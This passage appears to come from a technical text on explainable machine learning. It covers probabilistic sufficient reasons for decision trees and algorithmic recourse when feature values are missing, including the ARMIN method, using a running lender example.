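A single rare exception can force an ordinary sufficient reason to include another feature. A *δ-sufficient reason* tolerates some exceptions. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, define it for yes-or-no features with all completions equally likely. A selection y of the values in an instance x is a δ-sufficient reason if

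(number of completions of y with the same prediction as x) / (number of completions of y) ≥ δ

Setting δ = 1 gives back the original guarantee.

The same idea works with a continuous distribution in the lender example. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, and the refused applicant is at (2, 2).

| Values held fixed | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|
| x1 = 2 and x2 = 2 | 100% |
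| x1 = 2 | 75% |
| x2 = 2 | 75% |
| none | 71.9% |

With δ = 0.9, the explanation must include both values. With δ = 0.75, either one is enough. With δ = 0.7, the empty set qualifies because the lender refuses more than 70% of all applicants. If the threshold is below the overall refusal rate, the explanation therefore contains nothing about this applicant.

Finding such reasons is harder than finding ordinary ones. The algorithm that drops one feature at a time no longer works, because fixing more features can lower a probability, although it never breaks a guarantee. Arenas and colleagues give a three-feature example in which the tree's predictions must be 0 for (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) and 1 for everything else. For the instance (1, 1, 1), the figures are:

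| Number of features fixed | Completions with prediction 1 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| three | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| two | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| one | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| none | 5 of 8 | 62.5% |

With δ = 5/8, the algorithm starts with all three features and returns all three because it cannot drop any of them, even though the empty set also qualifies.

Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason for every decision tree and every δ. When δ = 1, the simple algorithm finds one in polynomial time. Finding the reason with the fewest features is hard for every fixed δ, including 1. The difficulty lies in searching through the combinations of features, since an algorithm can easily check a proposed reason by adding up the share of completions leaf by leaf.

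Two restrictions make the search tractable. The first limits how many features can occur both below any given node and elsewhere in the tree, which allows both problems to be solved in polynomial time. The second is monotonicity, which means that changing a feature from 0 to 1 never turns a prediction of 1 into 0, and it makes minimal reasons easy to find. Arenas and colleagues also report that SAT solvers can handle practical instances. For linear classifiers, *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) proves that even the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason is intractable to compute exactly.

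*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows non-uniform distributions and adds a global version that covers the whole model. The global version scores a set of features by the average probability that the prediction stays the same when a randomly drawn person keeps their values for the set and the other values are redrawn. For the lender with the distribution above, keeping x1 preserves the decision 72% of the time on average, but the probability varies widely between applicants. Every applicant with x1 below 1 is refused whatever x2 is, while an approved applicant with x1 = 1.5 would keep the approval only 12.5% of the time.

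Béjar and colleagues suggest extending probabilistic reasons to partially specified inputs. With z for the partial instance, T for the target classes, and X for a set of specified features, the condition becomes

P( κ(x) is in T, given that xᵢ = zᵢ for every i in X ) ≥ δ

Weighting the open features by probability would help in the two-class case that the set-valued method cannot explain. If x1 = 2 and x2 is spread evenly between 0 and 4, {x1} is a reason for refusal at δ = 0.75, provided the user sets T = {refuse}.

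Béjar and colleagues only conjecture that such reasons can be computed in a similar way to the others. Their algorithm for ordinary reasons drops one feature at a time, so it cannot be used here unchanged. A fully specified instance is a special case of a partial one, so the hardness results for trees also apply here. The conjecture could still hold in a weaker sense if leaving features unspecified makes the problem no harder than the probabilities already make it.

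### Recourse when a value is missing

Imputation can do more harm in recourse than in prediction, because a person may spend months following advice that doesn't apply to them. *Algorithmic Recourse with Missing Values* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2023) describes a loan applicant who earns $30,000 and doesn't disclose it. The system fills in the average income, $66,000, and calculates that paying off one existing loan would lead to approval, but at the applicant's real income it would not. The prediction is the same with either income, so checking only the prediction would miss the error.

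If the lender keeps using $66,000, the applicant gets the loan but may be unable to repay it. Kanamori and colleagues therefore require advice to work for the person's true feature values, even though the system never receives them.

Their method, ARMIN, doesn't settle on one imputation. It draws many plausible ones and looks for the cheapest change that works for at least a share ρ of them:

minimise c(a) subject to P( the model approves x̂ + a ) ≥ ρ

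Here a is the change, c(a) is its cost, and x̂ is a random completion. In the experiments, ARMIN drew 100 completions from a statistical model of the missing values and set ρ to 0.75. Solving for all 100 at once was often too slow, so it solved ten smaller problems with ten completions each and kept the lowest-cost change that worked for at least 75 of the 100.

In the lender example, suppose x1 starts at 2 and can rise, while x2 is fixed but unknown, with a uniform distribution between 0 and 4. Raising x1 by an amount a leads to approval if x2 is at least 3 − a, which has probability (1 + a)/4 for a up to 3.

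| Approach | Rise in x1 | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the average, x2 = 2 | 1 | 50% |
| ARMIN's condition with ρ = 0.75 | 2 | 75% |
| Require success for every completion | 3 | 100% |

The last row is the "one change for all" reading of group recourse, and ARMIN's condition is the same reading with some failures allowed.

Kanamori and colleagues tested ARMIN with three kinds of model on public datasets about credit, staff turnover, wine and students. Its advice worked for the true instance much more often than advice based on a single imputation. A robust baseline, which required the advice to work for every sampled completion, succeeded about as often but had higher costs. For logistic regression on the wine data, the baseline's average cost was 3.59 times ARMIN's.

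One example from the Give Me Some Credit data shows the pattern. The person's monthly income is missing.

| Method | Suggested change | Works for the true instance? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best change if income were known | 3 fewer payments over 90 days late | yes | 3.00 |
| Fill in the average income | use 0.49 less of available credit | no | 2.75 |
| Robust baseline | 3 fewer late payments and 0.36 less credit use | yes | 5.42 |
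| ARMIN | 3 fewer payments over 90 days late | yes | 3.00 |

ARMIN matches the best change, but that change requires undoing three late payments, which nobody can do. The example therefore shows that ARMIN can recover the right contrastive example, but recourse would need stricter limits on the changes.

Models that accept missing values without imputation have the same problem. In an XGBoost model for credit risk, deleting one feature replaced a single change that worked with four changes that didn't. Kanamori and colleagues also tested cases in which older or richer people withhold their income, but not cases in which people withhold low incomes. Imputed values would then tend to be too high, as in the $66,000 example, and a distribution learned from people who disclosed their income would have the same error.

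*Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) independently compares ten methods, including ARMIN, on small neural networks for four datasets, with one to three values deleted from each instance. Five of the methods are robust, meaning they are designed to give contrastive examples that stay valid when the model changes slightly. With one value missing, the median share of suggested changes that worked for the true instance was 85.6% for the robust methods and 71.3% for the others. With three missing, the figures fell to 70.3% and 58.9%.

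ARMIN did about as well as the robust methods. With two values missing and the same imputation technique for all methods, it had the highest success rate on power-plant data, at 75%. On concrete data, its success rate was 79%, below the best robust method's 93%, but its average cost was 0.31 instead of 0.73. Of all ten methods, ARMIN gave the least plausible contrastive examples, which often lay far from any real data. Leofante and colleagues suspect this is because one change has to work for several imputations.

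The choice of imputation mattered as much as the choice of method. On the power-plant data, one robust method succeeded 71% of the time when it filled missing values from similar instances and 35% of the time when it filled them with averages.

Almost all the contrastive examples were in the desired class. The failures came from applying the *difference* between the imputed instance and the example to a person whose values differed from the imputed instance's. Telling people the target instead of the difference would avoid this, as the common target of 3 did for the lender's applicants. But the target includes a value for the missing feature, and a person who cannot change that feature may be unable to reach it.

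The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) listed missing values among the field's open questions, and they are still a problem for every method in this comparison. *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) considers another option, obtaining missing values to give better recourse. If the lender asked for x2, the average rise in x1 would fall from 2 to 1.125, and the advice would always work. That option isn't available when applicants have good reason to keep the value private.

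### Probability compared with constraints

The lender refuses everyone with x1 = 2 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2, so the probability of refusal is 1 under every distribution on that group. If a group contains both refused and approved members, the probability can be anything between 0 and 1, depending on the distribution. From the constraints alone, an analyst can therefore draw only the conclusions that hold under every distribution. For a loosely described group, these may leave out most of what the analyst wants to know.

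Impossible people, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, can also block a guarantee. A good distribution gives them almost no weight, so no constraint is needed to exclude them. But naive Bayes treats age and experience as independent within each class, so it greatly overestimates the probability of this applicant. Sampling evenly inside a region, as ReasonX does to estimate fidelity, also gives such people too much weight.

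The distribution usually comes from records of past applicants, so it becomes wrong if the applicants change and is least reliable for small groups. A proof over all completions still holds in both cases.

Averages can also hide small groups. Suppose 980 of 1,000 refused applicants have recourse, and the other 20 are all over 60 with several dependants. A randomly chosen refused applicant has recourse with probability 98%, which would pass a 95% threshold. Breaking the figure down by age and dependants would reveal the problem, but the auditor would have to think of doing so. ReVer searches for such groups without the auditor having to specify them, though some of the regions it finds may contain nobody.

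The meaning of the threshold depends on what the constraints describe. If they describe one applicant with an undisclosed x2, a 75% success rate is that person's chance of success, and the applicant can decide whether to accept it. If they describe a group, the same advice doesn't work for a quarter of its members. In the lender's case, those members have x2 below 1 and started furthest from approval.
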